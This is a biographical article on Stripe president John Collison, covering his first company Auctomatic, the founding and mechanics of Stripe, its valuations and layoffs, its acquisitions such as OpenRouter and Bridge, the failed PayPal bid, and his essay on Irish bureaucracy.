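# John Collison: from Stripe co-founder to host of Cheeky Pint

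## Limerick, Auctomatic and Harvard, 2007 to 2010

John Collison is an Irish entrepreneur and the president of Stripe, the payments company he founded with his elder brother Patrick. He sold his first company at 17, and his career helps show how businesses came to take payments online. Since June 2025 he has hosted Cheeky Pint, a Stripe podcast whose guests include the heads of leading AI companies.

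Collison was born in Limerick in August 1990 and grew up in Dromineer, a village in County Tipperary. He went to secondary school at Castletroy College in Limerick. From the age of seven, he spent summers at Dublin City University's Centre for Talented Youth, where he took courses in laboratory medicine, maths and journalism. His family regarded him as very much a product of Irish schooling, according to Holden's 2009 newspaper profile, *Harvard next on menu for knowledge-hungry dot.com high flyer*.

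The brothers started their first company in Limerick, while John was still at school there. A 2021 Forbes profile instead described them as "escaping" Limerick, which it likened to a war zone. John called this "daft", Patrick rejected the idea that they had overcome anything, and Forbes removed the article from its website that April after protests.

Some biographies also wrongly list Croma, a programming language, among John's achievements. It was Patrick's school science project, and it won him the BT Young Scientist of the Year competition, a national contest for school students, in 2005, when John was 14. In a March 2008 report, *Limerick teens sell software firm in multimillion deal*, Collins credited Croma to Patrick and described it as a way to simplify building web applications. The confusion dates back to at least 2009, when Corcoran's *Millionaire Auctomatic founder aces Leaving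 Cert* named John as the 2005 winner.

### From Shuppa to Auctomatic

John said in an interview for The Irish Times' *Getting right down to business in TY* that the company started in February 2007. "TY" is transition year, an optional year in the middle of Irish secondary school with no state examination at the end. John was 16, and he said he would not have had time for the project in either of the next two years. The brothers called the company Shuppa, after *siopa*, the Irish word for shop. Both already traded on eBay, and they built several prototypes meant to make buying online easier.

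They could not raise money in Ireland from Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish companies, or from the other early-stage investors they tried. John later complained about the agency on the Irish television chat show *The Late Late Show*, and journalists often mentioned the refusal. Neither Collins nor RTÉ's *Limerick brothers sell company for millions* gave the agency's reasons, but most public funders would have found it hard to back two teenagers with prototypes.

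Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests small sums in very young companies, was more receptive. It gave the brothers $10,000, mentoring and legal help in exchange for a stake in the business. It had also backed Harjeet and Kulveer Taggar, cousins and Oxford graduates whose company, Boso ("Buy Online Sell Online"), began as a classified-advertising site for students. The Taggars had since turned to tools for eBay sellers. Y Combinator introduced the two pairs and suggested they merge. John said that he and Patrick had been working on the buyer's side of online trading and the Taggars on the seller's, and that the four settled on the seller's side. The merged company was called Auctomatic.

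Accounts differ on the order of events. In John's version, the Collisons received Y Combinator's money before they were introduced to the Taggars. According to the company's press release, which the Irish blog post *Teenage Kicks* (2008) reproduced, the two start-ups merged and Y Combinator then funded the merged company. Collins reported that Y Combinator had backed the Taggars separately, three months before it backed the Collisons, which fits John's version better.

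Auctomatic was a web service for people and firms that sold heavily on eBay. It had modules to help sellers with hundreds of items manage inventory, organise photographs, lay out auction pages from templates and see which auctions were drawing buyers. Y Combinator's directory entry, *Auctomatic*, also lists Amazon and Overstock as supported marketplaces. Collins dates the launch to the summer of 2007, while the press release dates it to October.

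John's role is harder to establish. He helped to start the Limerick company and build its prototypes, and he spent three months in San Francisco in the summer of 2007, after the merger. Holden credited the brothers jointly with writing the software, but no contemporary report separates John's code from Patrick's. His formal standing is also unclear. The press release called him a co-founder, and Collins counted him among four main shareholders. But Y Combinator lists only the Taggars and Patrick as founders, and the same three signed the company's accounts as its directors. Those accounts, in Live Current Media's *Financial Statements of Entity, Inc* (Entity was Auctomatic's legal name), mention only three major stockholders. John's age and his return to school may explain why his name is missing. He can most safely be described as a co-founder of the business that went into the merger, who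 then worked on the merged company for part of its short life.

### The sale

Auctomatic's well-known backers included Chris Sacca and Paul Buchheit, both formerly of Google, where Buchheit had led the development of Gmail. Between August 2007 and January 2008, the company raised only $115,000 in loans that could convert into shares and about $33,000 by selling shares. It put a second round of fundraising on hold when a buyer appeared. By May 2008 it had lost $296,484 in its first year and had $3,066 in cash, and its auditors expressed substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. The buyer lent it about $67,000, repayable on demand, on the day the two sides signed the merger agreement, which helped keep it going until the sale closed.

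The buyer was Communicate.com, a Vancouver company that owned valuable domain names and was about to rename itself Live Current Media. The Irish Times called the company "huge". Its turnover in 2006 was $8.4 million, most of it from one perfume website. According to Collins, two large American internet companies also bid, which pushed up the price.

The two sides signed on March 25, 2008, for a reported $5 million. Communicate.com's *Form 8-K* (2008), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists the terms as $2 million in cash, less certain debts, and $3 million in the buyer's own shares. When the deal closed in May, Auctomatic's shareholders received about $1.05 million in cash, with another $800,000 due a year later. The buyer held back 413,604 of roughly a million shares for founders who stayed in their jobs, to be released over three years. Live Current Media's *Pro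 Forma Consolidated Financial Statements* treat those shares as pay rather than part of the price, and put the cost of the purchase at $3.2 million, including $376,052 in transaction costs. That figure was preliminary, but it is a better guide than $5 million to what the buyer thought it was paying for the company itself.

How much John made is not public. Newspapers called both brothers millionaires, but the claim came from Patrick, who made it only about himself. Live Current Media (2009) later told the regulator that the held-back shares were for three members of Auctomatic's management. The three founders in the merger agreement were Patrick and the Taggars, so John may not have received any of those shares. Without them, and after debts, the package comes to about $3.6 million, with the remaining shares valued at the agreed $3 each. A quarter of that is roughly $900,000, but John may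 have held more or less than a quarter, and outside investors also had a claim on part of the total. John, who was 17, said at the time that he could perhaps afford a car but not the insurance.

### School and Harvard

John was in fifth year when the company was sold, although some later profiles place the sale in his transition year. He had yet to sit the Leaving Certificate, the exam that ends Irish secondary school and governs university entry. Patrick went to Vancouver as the buyer's director of engineering. John stayed at Castletroy College and planned to work for the new owners over the summer of 2008.

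He sat ten Leaving Certificate subjects in June 2009 and received eight A1s, the top grade, and two A2s, the grade below it. The Irish Times' *Teenage millionaire scores eight A1s* reported that he was one of 11 students in the country with eight A1s that year. Rory Crotty, a student in Cork, received nine, as The Irish Times' *Eight A1s puts software millionaire on track for Harvard* reported the day after the results came out. Bailiwick Express, a Channel Islands news site, later wrongly credited Collison with the highest Leaving Certificate mark ever.

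Five American universities offered John a place, including Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He chose Harvard and arrived in September 2009, thinking of studying physics and statistics, with some Chinese. People close to him told Holden that he did not want Auctomatic to define him and would consider the whole venture a failure if it did. They expected him to range widely and named politics, writing and health as possible directions, but they called physics his passion.

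Before he left Ireland, John promised his mother that he would not drop out of Harvard, according to *The new power player in online payments* (Helft, 2013), a Fortune profile of the brothers. Patrick had already left MIT. John completed no more than his first year and left in 2010, before choosing a major, to work with his brother on the company that became Stripe.

### Taking a card payment in 2009

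The idea for that company came from the trouble of setting up card payments at Auctomatic. The founders had to go through several rounds of arrangements to accept credit cards before they could charge for their software, and they kept putting this off by extending their customers' free trials. Auctomatic's audited accounts are consistent with this. They show no sales revenue for its first year, only $5,200 of "other income", much of which may have been the $4,270 that Auctomatic billed the Taggars' earlier company for consulting. A start-up with a new product has other reasons to delay charging, so the difficulty of accepting cards was probably not the whole explanation.

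Patrick had seen how much easier it was to charge for software when someone else handled the payments. He wrote an early iPhone app and gave it away, then began charging $5 for it once Apple opened its App Store, which collected the money for him. The proceeds covered his tuition at MIT. He told Helft that he would never have charged for the app if he had needed a merchant account.

In 2009, a small company that wanted to take card payments on its own website usually started by applying for a merchant account, which is an account with a bank or processor that lets a business accept cards. The owner submitted details of the business, its finances and its expected sales, and often had to pass a personal credit check. Banks had reason to be careful because a cardholder can dispute a charge weeks after paying, and if the seller has spent the money and closed down by then, the bank may have to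 cover the refund. This made a new company with young founders and no trading history an unattractive applicant.

The business also needed a payment gateway, software that passes a customer's card details from a website to the companies that process the payment. The gateway often came from a different supplier, with its own contract and monthly fee, and someone had to link it to the merchant account.

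After the paperwork was done, a developer connected the website to the gateway through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use another's services. The website might send a command to charge $20 to a particular card, and the gateway would send back a code for approval or refusal. The developer also had to handle declined cards, expired cards, refunds and, for subscriptions, monthly charges to the same card. If card numbers passed through the company's own computers, the card networks' security rules applied to those computers too.

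The company could not make a sale until then. The customer typed in a card number, the website sent it to the gateway, and the gateway passed it to a processor. The processor sent the request through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The bank approved or refused the charge, and its answer came back the same way in a few seconds. The money usually took some days to arrive, and several of the companies along the way kept a fee.

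Anthony Casalena, the chief executive of the website-building company Squarespace, told Helft that getting set up used to take weeks. Small sellers could avoid the wait by using PayPal, which let them take cards without their own merchant account, but its simplest version sent customers to PayPal's site to pay. Developers who wanted the payment form inside their own product generally had to deal with the bank, the gateway and the code themselves.

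## How Stripe began and what it changed about online payments

The Collisons started work on what became Stripe in the autumn of 2009, soon after John arrived at Harvard, and opened it to the public in September 2011. At first they were also building iPhone apps and going to classes, John said in *Putting Startup Success in Perspective* (2015), a talk at Stanford. John was studying physics, and Patrick was studying mathematics and physics at MIT, according to Mangalindan's *Stripe wants to reboot online payments* (2012). Helft writes that Patrick left MIT before John went to Harvard. But Patrick told The Irish Times in 2011 (*Brothers net $2m funding for web project*) that both were students when they began, so he had probably gone back after the break he took for Auctomatic.

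Sources date the founding to either 2009 or 2010, depending on what they count. Huet dates the first lines of code to 2009 in *Eight tips for API design*, a talk he gave for Stripe. The headline of a post by Ohanian, *Stripe (YC S09) raises $20M Series B from General Catalyst, Redpoint*, also places the company in Y Combinator's summer 2009 batch, although that is earlier than the date John gives and Stripe never went through the usual programme. The first customer came in January 2010, and the brothers went full-time that autumn. If the founding means the point at which people could use Stripe, 2010 is the better date.

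### The first version

Most of the detail about the idea's origin comes from Patrick. In Mixergy's *Stripe*, a 2012 interview, he described Change Feeds, a small tool he had built to alert people when a web page changed. He looked into charging for it, guessed that setting up payments would take a day, and decided to build another feature instead. Much the same happened with a tool for tracking App Store sales. Meanwhile, companies such as Slicehost had begun renting out servers in minutes, with no sales call or contract, and Patrick thought card payments should work that way too. John remembered telling his brother, "How hard can it be?", though Helft attributes the line to both of them. John told the Stanford audience that it proved difficult for two years.

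John Collison and his brother Patrick built the first version of Stripe in Buenos Aires during the January break. They went there because their student visas did not let them work in the United States and they thought Ireland would be too distracting. Money from Auctomatic helped pay for the trip. About ten days after they arrived, Ross Boucher was using Stripe to take real payments at 280 North, a Y Combinator company that made tools for building web applications. Boucher was a friend and later became one of Stripe's first employees.

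At that point, the product did little except charge a card when Boucher sent it a card number and an amount. He could not refund a customer, and the brothers needed another couple of days to build a way to get the money to him. They also did some of the work by hand. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, wrote in an essay on start-ups that the founders gave early users "instant" merchant accounts by signing them up for traditional ones behind the scenes (Graham, 2013).

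No source specifies which code John wrote in these months and which Patrick wrote. When the Stanford interviewer asked about the division of labour, John said it was "totally unclear in the beginning" and that "we both just tackled it". Patrick became chief executive and John president later, at about the time they went full-time.

### How a payment worked

By the launch, a developer could open an account on Stripe's website with a name, a phone number and a few other details, and start charging cards the same day. The developer added Stripe.js, a small piece of code, to the payment page, which stayed on the seller's own site and could look however the seller wanted.

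When a customer entered a card number and pressed the pay button, Stripe.js sent the card details straight from the customer's browser to Stripe. Stripe stored them and sent back a token that stood in for the card number. The browser passed the token to the seller's server with the order. The server then sent Stripe the token, the amount and a secret key that identified the seller. Stripe sent the request through the card system to the customer's bank, as a gateway and processor would have done, and told the seller whether the charge had succeeded. Seven days later, it paid the money into the seller's ordinary bank account.

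With Stripe, sellers no longer had to apply for a merchant account or sign a separate contract with a gateway. They also no longer had to sign up separately with American Express and Discover, as many had done before. Stripe told developers on its website that it would handle "everything", including stored cards and subscriptions, as quoted in ChannelX's *Payments ‘Young Pretender’ Stripe.com raises $20m* (2012).

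PayPal, Google Checkout and Amazon's payment service already offered quick sign-up, but Patrick complained that they sent buyers to another site and suited only small sellers. Stripe combined quick sign-up with a payment form that the seller controlled. It also kept the records in one place. With a separate gateway and merchant account, a seller might see a deposit of $457.13 and have no easy way to tell which sales it covered. Stripe handled both, so it could list the sales behind each deposit. Patrick said the brothers had built this display because it was easy, and then found that accountants loved it.

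At launch, all of this worked only for sellers in the United States, and only with cards.

### The risks Stripe took on

Stripe let sellers start before vetting them closely, which made it an obvious target for fraud. Its main protection was the seven-day wait. According to Startup Grind's *The Collison Brothers and Story Behind The Founding Of Stripe*, the founders said they could not detect fraud overnight, and the wait gave them time to work out what sort of business they were dealing with.

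The wait before paying sellers gave Stripe only limited protection, because many disputes arrive after the seller has the money. Stripe had generally taken over the bank's risk of having to cover a failed seller's refunds, so it was betting that it could spot bad sellers from their early sales about as well as a bank could from an application form.

The other burden was complying with PCI, the card industry's security standard. Stripe.js kept card numbers off the seller's computers. Patrick said in 2012 that this took sellers outside the standard altogether. He also said that Stripe.js came much later than the first product and was on its fourth or fifth major version. In a later history of its API, Stripe said only that the code helped sellers avoid tedious requirements. Stripe now held the card numbers and had to pass the audits itself.

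Laws against money laundering also require banks to check who their customers are, and this duty remained however the sign-up page was designed. John told the Stanford audience that the reasons for the paperwork sounded sensible when bankers explained them, and that he and Patrick had to step back and object that the internet did not work that way.

### "Seven lines of code"

Bloomberg Businessweek later put "seven lines of code" on its cover, and the phrase became a company slogan. When Stripe went back to check, it found that the example on its 2011 home page had seven required lines and two optional ones, for a description of the sale and the card's security code. A developer could paste the seven lines into a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and immediately see a successful card payment.

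Those lines created one charge. They did not include a payment form or handle declined cards, refunds or delivery of the goods. They also sent the card details directly, without a token, so a shop that copied them would have been handling card numbers itself. The slogan fairly describes a first test. Stripe says the test *felt* like seven lines, and that developers probably never believed a finished system would be so short.

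At least one customer ran its business more or less this way. Patrick visited a company that sold expensive robots and found that someone typed the command by hand for each order. Stripe then added a button for making a single charge.

Subscriptions show how much more complicated a real business could be than the example. Patrick at first thought Stripe should leave them to developers, who could charge the same card every month. But about half of the users asked for help. Some wanted to bill quarterly, offer discounts, or charge for half a month, and they all needed to know what to do when a card failed. By 2012 Stripe was on its third version of the feature.

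### What it cost

Stripe charged 2.9% of each sale plus 30 cents, according to Startup Grind's February 2012 history of the company. The Next Web reported the same price later that year and specified that it applied to successful transactions. There is no sign that the price was different at the launch in September 2011.

On a $100 sale, the seller paid $2.90 plus a fixed 30 cents, or $3.20. On a $5 sale, the seller paid 14.5 cents plus the same 30 cents, or about 45 cents, which was 9% of the price. The fixed charge was larger than the percentage fee on sales below about $10, so this was an expensive way to sell very cheap things.

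Stripe was not the cheapest processor for larger sales. The founders argued that other companies' prices left out set-up fees, monthly fees and charges for failed payments, whereas Stripe users who made no sales paid no fees. This mattered most to people who were not yet sure they had a business. Patrick also found that many sellers did not know what they were paying. When he asked to see their statements, the real cost usually differed from the figure they had given him. Stripe kept only a small part of its fee, and the rest went to card networks and other payment companies.

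### The first users

Many of Stripe's early customers were other Y Combinator companies. John said these companies knew Stripe was not going to "disappear in the morning". That was a reasonable worry about a payments company run by two people of about 20.

When someone agreed to try Stripe, the Collisons would say, "Right then, give me your laptop", and set it up on the spot. Y Combinator calls this the "Collison installation", and Graham's essay made it famous. He wrote that more diffident founders ask people whether they will try a test version and then promise to send a link. According to notes on one of Patrick's talks, published by davidsnotes in *Y Combinator*, Patrick explained that people would say yes and then keep putting it off. Graham credits the technique to both brothers and does not say which of them did more of the installing.

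After that, according to John, the software emailed the founders whenever a user ran into an error, and occasionally phoned them. They often fixed the problem at once and wrote to tell the user, which some people found a little creepy. Customers could join a chat room at any hour or come to the office for help. Each page of the Stripe site had a box for reporting problems with it, and anyone who used it got a reply within about ten minutes. Patrick said he and John handled all the support for the first year.

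For a long time, new Stripe users needed an invitation from an existing user. This limited their number, but it also meant that most arrived with a recommendation and a friend who knew how to use the product. John thought the early users' enthusiasm was better evidence of Stripe's promise than their number, but he was speaking after Stripe had succeeded, and many failed start-ups have also had a few devoted users.

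### A bank, investors and a first engineer

Stripe at first ran on another payments company's service, which was enough for friends to test the product. The brothers decided they could not control the whole experience that way and brought the work in-house. Card networks generally admit sellers through member banks, so Stripe still had to find a bank that would accept businesses Stripe had approved in minutes. Patrick blamed banking partnerships for much of the delay before the launch.

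Patrick and John said they "didn't look great on paper", and they wanted investors partly for credibility. Y Combinator had already invested between $20,000 and $30,000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, met them after speaking at a Y Combinator dinner, apparently in the summer of 2010, and offered to invest. Both brothers have described criticising online payments to him. Patrick recalled, in The Irish Times' *Patrick and John Collison*, that he realised halfway through the meeting that attacking PayPal might not be the best strategy. Thiel later told Fortune (2015) that discussing payments with Patrick was like talking to Mark Zuckerberg about social networking in 2004. He dated that conversation to 2011, so he may have meant a later one.

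News of a $2 million investment in Stripe came out in March 2011. Silicon Republic (2011) listed the backers as Thiel, fellow PayPal co-founder Elon Musk, and the firms Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and SV Angel. The deal reportedly valued Stripe at about $20 million before it had launched anything. Patrick would not confirm the names at the time, but John Collison later called Thiel their "first significant investor".

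Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI and appeared on John's podcast, was Stripe's first engineer apart from the founders. He left MIT to join in 2010, when the company was still called /dev/payments. The name was a programmers' joke, and it caused trouble because many forms do not allow slashes in a company name. The conference site AI Engineer describes him as the "founding engineer" of a company that then had four employees, while Business Insider's *One of the first employees of $3.5 billion startup Stripe is leaving* is less specific about his role.

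Brockman writes in *#define CTO* that he designed the server architecture and created the vault that held customers' card numbers. So someone other than the Collison brothers built an important part of the early product. He also ran recruiting, wrote guides to the company's culture, and later became chief technology officer, which he said was only a name for what he was already doing. When he left in 2015, Stripe had about 250 employees.

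The public launch in September 2011 was small. John remembered having 50 users, while Patrick put the number at about 100.

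## President of Stripe: growth, setbacks and acquisitions

John Collison has been Stripe's president, and Patrick its chief executive, since about the time they went full-time in late 2010. The exact date he became president is not on record, but Stanford already listed him as president when he spoke there in February 2015.

*John Collison's Land Grab* (2023), a profile in the technology news site The Information, is the fullest account of how the brothers divide their work at Stripe. It draws on interviews with more than two dozen friends, employees and investors, though both brothers declined to take part. From 2010, Patrick focused on software and other technical work, while John handled sales, marketing and public relations, and for a time ran Stripe's Twitter account. John later took on sales to large companies and expansion overseas, and began writing the company's annual letter in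 the style of Warren Buffett's letters to shareholders.

John shares the title of president with Will Gaybrick, a long-serving executive who was "president of product and business" by April 2025, according to an organisation chart by The Information. John's authority comes more from being a founder than from the title. In 2023 he owned about 12% of the company, roughly the same as Patrick, and the brothers were the only executives on its board.

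### From $95 billion to $50 billion

Stripe is a private company, so its valuation comes from the price investors agree to pay for its shares in occasional deals. Some raise money for the company, while others are tender offers, in which investors or the company buy shares from existing holders, such as staff.

| Date | Valuation | Type of deal |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | $9.2 billion | Funding round |
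| March 2021 | $95 billion | Funding round |
| March 2023 | $50 billion | Funding round, mainly to let staff sell shares |
| February 2025 | $91.5 billion | Tender offer |
| February 2026 | $159 billion | Tender offer |

Stripe's sales kept growing while its valuation fell by nearly half. Figures in *John Collison’s Land Grab* imply that net revenue, what Stripe keeps after paying banks and card networks, rose from about $1.7 billion in 2020 to $3.2 billion in 2022. Investors therefore valued Stripe at roughly 57 times the previous year's net revenue in March 2021 and about 16 times in March 2023.

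This was partly because higher interest rates had lowered the price of fast-growing technology companies in general. But Stripe had problems of its own. Its growth slowed from 57% in 2021 to 23% in 2022, just after it had doubled its staff from about 4,000 to 8,000. One investor passed around a comparison in which Stripe spent five or six times as much per employee as Adyen, a Dutch competitor. Managers complained of a "watermelon problem", in which projects looked green from outside but were red inside because staff had not passed bad news upwards.

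In November 2022 Stripe laid off 14% of its staff, more than 1,000 people. John and Patrick announced the layoffs together on a video call. In their email to employees, the brothers said they had been much too optimistic about how fast the internet economy would grow in the next two years and had let operating costs rise too quickly. James Dyett, a former sales executive at Stripe, thought they had simply made the same mistake as their peers, who expected pandemic trends to continue.

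Dhivya Suryadevara, the Stripe finance chief whom John had recruited from General Motors, announced in January 2023 that she was leaving. Payments Dive's *Stripe CFO exiting to handle ‘family matters’* reported that John took over the finance department while the company looked for a replacement. He also began approving significant increases in hiring himself.

His most urgent task was to raise money. Many employees held stock grants that were about to expire. Stripe needed several billion dollars to cover the taxes due and to let nearly 10,000 current and former staff sell shares without a stock-market listing. John led the pitch to investors. "We have no Ebitda in a market that only cares about Ebitda," he joked to the bankers, referring to a common measure of profit. Some investors balked at a valuation of $55 billion, and over a weekend in February he decided to offer a lower price. Stripe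 raised about $7 billion at a valuation of $50 billion.

Josh Kushner, the founder of the investment firm Thrive Capital, called John's work as interim finance chief "unbelievable". His praise is weak evidence of how much John contributed, because Thrive had just committed nearly $2 billion to Stripe and John had been in the job for only a few months. Stripe did recover. It expected an Ebitda profit of about $100 million in 2023, and the brothers described it as "robustly profitable" in 2025. It cut nearly 300 jobs in January 2025 but still planned to grow to 10,000 employees by the end of that year.

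The size of the recovery depends on the starting date. In August 2026, the brothers and Gaybrick told investors that Stripe's share price had risen by an average of 31% a year over ten years. Lex's *The Robot that ate the GDP of the Internet*, a financial technology newsletter article, reprints their letter. That period began around the time of the $9.2 billion valuation. From the 2021 peak to February 2026, the company's value rose by only about 11% a year.

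John has long resisted the idea that Stripe must list its shares. When an Irish journalist asked him in 2021 whether a listing was inevitable, he answered "No". A person who attended the 2023 investor meetings said John had promised there that Stripe would go public someday, but a company spokesperson denied it. The 2026 letter calls private ownership a "growing advantage" in an unpredictable period.

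### Payment volume and revenue

Stripe most often quotes its payment volume, the total value of the payments that businesses put through it. Alongside the February 2026 tender offer, Stripe announced that this volume reached $1.9 trillion in 2025, up 34% from the year before. The company compares this to 1.6% of world GDP. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but payment volume is not a share of GDP, which counts only final goods and services. Payment volume also includes sales between businesses, so it can count the same product more than once.

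Almost all of this money belongs to Stripe's customers. In 2024, the last year for which both payment volume and revenue are available, Stripe handled $1.4 trillion in payments, according to an extract from its letter in Marginal Revolution's *Stripe’s Annual Letter* (2025). The Information put its revenue that year at $5.1 billion, or about 36 cents for every $100 of payments. That is far below Stripe's standard fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the $5.1 billion is almost certainly what remained after Stripe paid the other companies involved in each payment. Large customers also negotiate lower fees.

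### Billing, stablecoins and shopping by AI

Thin margins on payments give Stripe a reason to sell other products to the same customers. It had offered subscriptions since its early days, and in 2018 it launched a fuller billing product that sends invoices and manages recurring charges. Growth was slow at first. In early 2023, Stripe told investors that everything besides payments brought in only about 9% of its revenue.

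By early 2025, more than 300,000 companies were using Stripe's billing product. The group of products around it, which also handles tax and accounting tasks, was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $500 million, which Stripe expected to reach $1 billion during 2026. At the end of 2025, Stripe also bought Metronome, whose software charges customers according to how much they use. Charging by usage matters to AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both Metronome customers, because every request to a model uses computing power, and a heavy user on a flat monthly fee can cost them more than the fee covers.

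Stripe entered the stablecoin business by buying Bridge, a two-year-old company, for $1.1 billion in a deal completed in February 2025. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Bridge converts ordinary money into stablecoins and back, so a business can send dollars abroad without passing them through a chain of banks. It also worked with Visa on a card that takes stablecoins from the customer's balance and pays the shop in local currency.

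The brothers wrote in their 2025 annual letter, which John read aloud in Cheeky Pint's *Stripe’s 2025 annual letter* (2026), that stablecoin payments had doubled to about $400 billion that year and that Bridge's volume had more than quadrupled. They also described a weakness in existing blockchains, the shared digital ledgers on which stablecoins move. A burst of speculation by other traders on one blockchain had delayed a Bridge customer's payouts by 12 hours and raised the cost of each transaction 35-fold.

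To make blockchain payments more reliable, Stripe developed a blockchain called Tempo with the investment firm Paradigm, whose co-founder Matt Huang sits on Stripe's board. The Information reported in February 2026 that Stripe's stablecoin start-up had run into trouble with sanctions and scammers.

The company's other large bet is agentic commerce, in which an AI system finds, chooses or pays for goods on a person's behalf. In September 2025 Stripe and OpenAI released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared set of rules that lets an AI service and a shop exchange orders and payments. The AI system passes the shop a token that stands in for the buyer's card, much as Stripe's code had done for websites in 2011. The system never handles the card number. OpenAI used the protocol to let people buy things inside ChatGPT.

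The annual letter set out five levels of agentic commerce. At the first, the AI system only fills in the order form. At the second, it searches from a description of what the buyer needs, and at the third, it remembers the buyer's tastes. At the fourth, a parent can ask it to do the back-to-school shopping for under $400 and leave every choice to it. At the fifth, it buys the supplies without being asked. The brothers thought the industry was on the edge of the first two levels and that people had overhyped the idea too early.

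Their caution was soon justified. John called the ChatGPT partnership "huge" in his reading on February 24, 2026, and in early March OpenAI abruptly pulled back from shopping. The Information reported that this left several partners in limbo, including PayPal and Etsy. Stripe had partly hedged, since its tools also work with a rival protocol from Google.

### OpenRouter

In August 2026 Stripe agreed to its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to more than 400 AI models through a single connection. Developers who use several models would otherwise need a separate account, code and bill for each. OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs a suitable model, taking account of price, speed and whether the service is working. OpenRouter (2026) says it handles over 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to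 measure and charge for use.

The investor letter explains the purchase by comparing AI with money. According to the letter, Stripe grew because every developer needed a simple way to manage revenue, and every developer will soon need a simple way to manage "intelligence" too. Models differ in cost and quality, and new ones appear every week, so a business has to decide which tasks justify an expensive one. Stripe could route each request, measure its cost and bill the customer for it. Its fraud-detection system already protects many large AI companies from people who steal their services, for example by abusing free trials.

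Lex thinks the strategy is strong but rejects the claim that intelligence is a kind of currency. He regards it as a commodity, like electricity, whose price depends on supply and demand. He also sees a tension between the letter's promise to stand up for small businesses and the economic power Stripe is collecting. Another difficulty is that Stripe's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would now own a service that steers business towards or away from their models. OpenRouter has promised to keep treating every model equally.

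Bloomberg's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) reported the first figure, more than $7 billion, on August 16. Stripe confirmed the deal three days later, but there is no official price. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, noted that The New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, gave the price as $8 billion. The evidence allows nothing more precise than a range of $7 billion to just over $8 billion. Even the lowest figure is more than five times the $1.3 billion at which investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter a few months earlier.

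It is also unclear whether the deal has closed. The investor letter said it was expected to close "in the coming weeks". Lex described it as closed that same week, but may have confused the agreement with the deal's completion.

### The bid for PayPal

Stripe was pursuing an even larger deal that summer. It and Advent International, a private equity firm, offered $60.50 a share for PayPal, or about $53 billion. The brothers had criticised PayPal's service when they pitched Stripe to Peter Thiel.

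In *Why the PayPal takeover fell apart*, Primack (2026) attributes the failure to a disagreement about why PayPal's share price had risen. The shares stood at $43.49 on February 24, when Bloomberg first reported Stripe's interest. Stripe and Advent approached PayPal in early April and received no reply. The shares had already risen by the time their offer of $60.50 a share became public on July 14, and on August 13 they closed slightly above it, at $60.59. Stripe thought its own interest had pushed the price up, while PayPal credited its turnaround plan under a new chief executive and so considered the offer far too low.

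Stripe and Advent gave up their bid for PayPal on August 27, though some online profiles still describe it as active. PayPal's shares fell 12% when the market opened the next morning, which is why Primack thinks Stripe has the slightly stronger argument. But the shares closed at $52.66 on August 31, 21% above the February price. PayPal's recovery probably explains some of that difference, though lingering hopes of another offer could too. Primack thought the two sides might return to talks, but thought it more likely that PayPal would sell some of its smaller businesses.

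### Arguments about government

Both brothers signed the 2025 annual letter, so its political views are Patrick's as much as John's. Its closing argument starts from the work of Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Mokyr observed that useful technologies have often failed because regulators, committees and courts also have a say in what people adopt. He also wrote about the "Republic of Letters", the network of scholars whose exchange of ideas helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. The Collisons say that people now live in a "Republic of Permissions" instead.

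They want an overhaul of nuclear regulation, and faster and cheaper clinical trials so that patients benefit from drugs discovered with AI. They would also reduce the burdens of the European Union's AI Act and stop local rules from blocking drones and self-driving lorries. They accept that many restrictions have sensible motives and ask governments to weigh the restrictions against what they prevent. They do not do this for any of the letter's own examples, and Stripe would profit from faster adoption of AI.

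John made a more detailed case under his own name in an Irish Times essay, *Ireland is going backwards. Here's how to get it moving* (Collison, 2025). Ireland's population has grown from 3.5 million to 5.5 million since he was born, and the country has not built enough homes, water pipes, power lines or railways to keep up. Dublin's metro has been in planning for 25 years. He argues that money is not the main obstacle, that local objectors are only part of the problem, and that politicians already know voters are angry.

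He says this is because ministers no longer have the power to decide. After the corruption scandals of the 1980s and 1990s, Ireland moved power from politicians to officials and agencies. It has created 303 new public bodies since 2000, compared with 74 in the previous 25 years. Voters cannot remove the people who run them, and each body pursues its own goal without having to weigh it against others. For example, planners refused to let a developer replace an old office building in central Dublin because construction would emit carbon. Collison expects the offices to be built on green fields instead, and workers to drive further and emit more as a result.

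He proposes that ministers take back some of this power. His model is a Canadian law that lets the cabinet give a major project all its permits at once. He praises Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, for it, without mentioning that Carney had been on Stripe's board until that year. He also wants planning rules specific enough that builders know in advance what they may build, and he recommends the proposals of Progress Ireland, a think tank he helps fund.

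The editor of The Irish Times wrote in *Message from the Editor* (2025) that it had been a while since one opinion piece caused as much discussion as the essay. Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, agreed that it was time for the "pendulum to swing back", The Irish Times (2025) reported. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland ‘hog-tied’ to progress-delaying bureaucracy, former ceann comhairle says* (2025), Seán Ó Fearghaíl, a former speaker of the Irish parliament, praised the essay's analysis and said he had made similar points to his own party for years, "but alas, to no avail".

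Experts were more divided in The Journal's *What Stripe's John Collison gets right*. Barra Roantree, an economist at Trinity College Dublin, broadly agreed with Collison. He pointed to Dublin's new bus corridors, which planners announced in 2018. They have needed thousands of pages of environmental reports, and the first will not open for another three years. Lauren Tuite, a Green Party councillor, disputed Collison's claim that new projects rarely meet big protests. She listed cycle routes that locals had fiercely opposed, often with politicians' encouragement. If she is right, giving politicians more power could slow some projects down.

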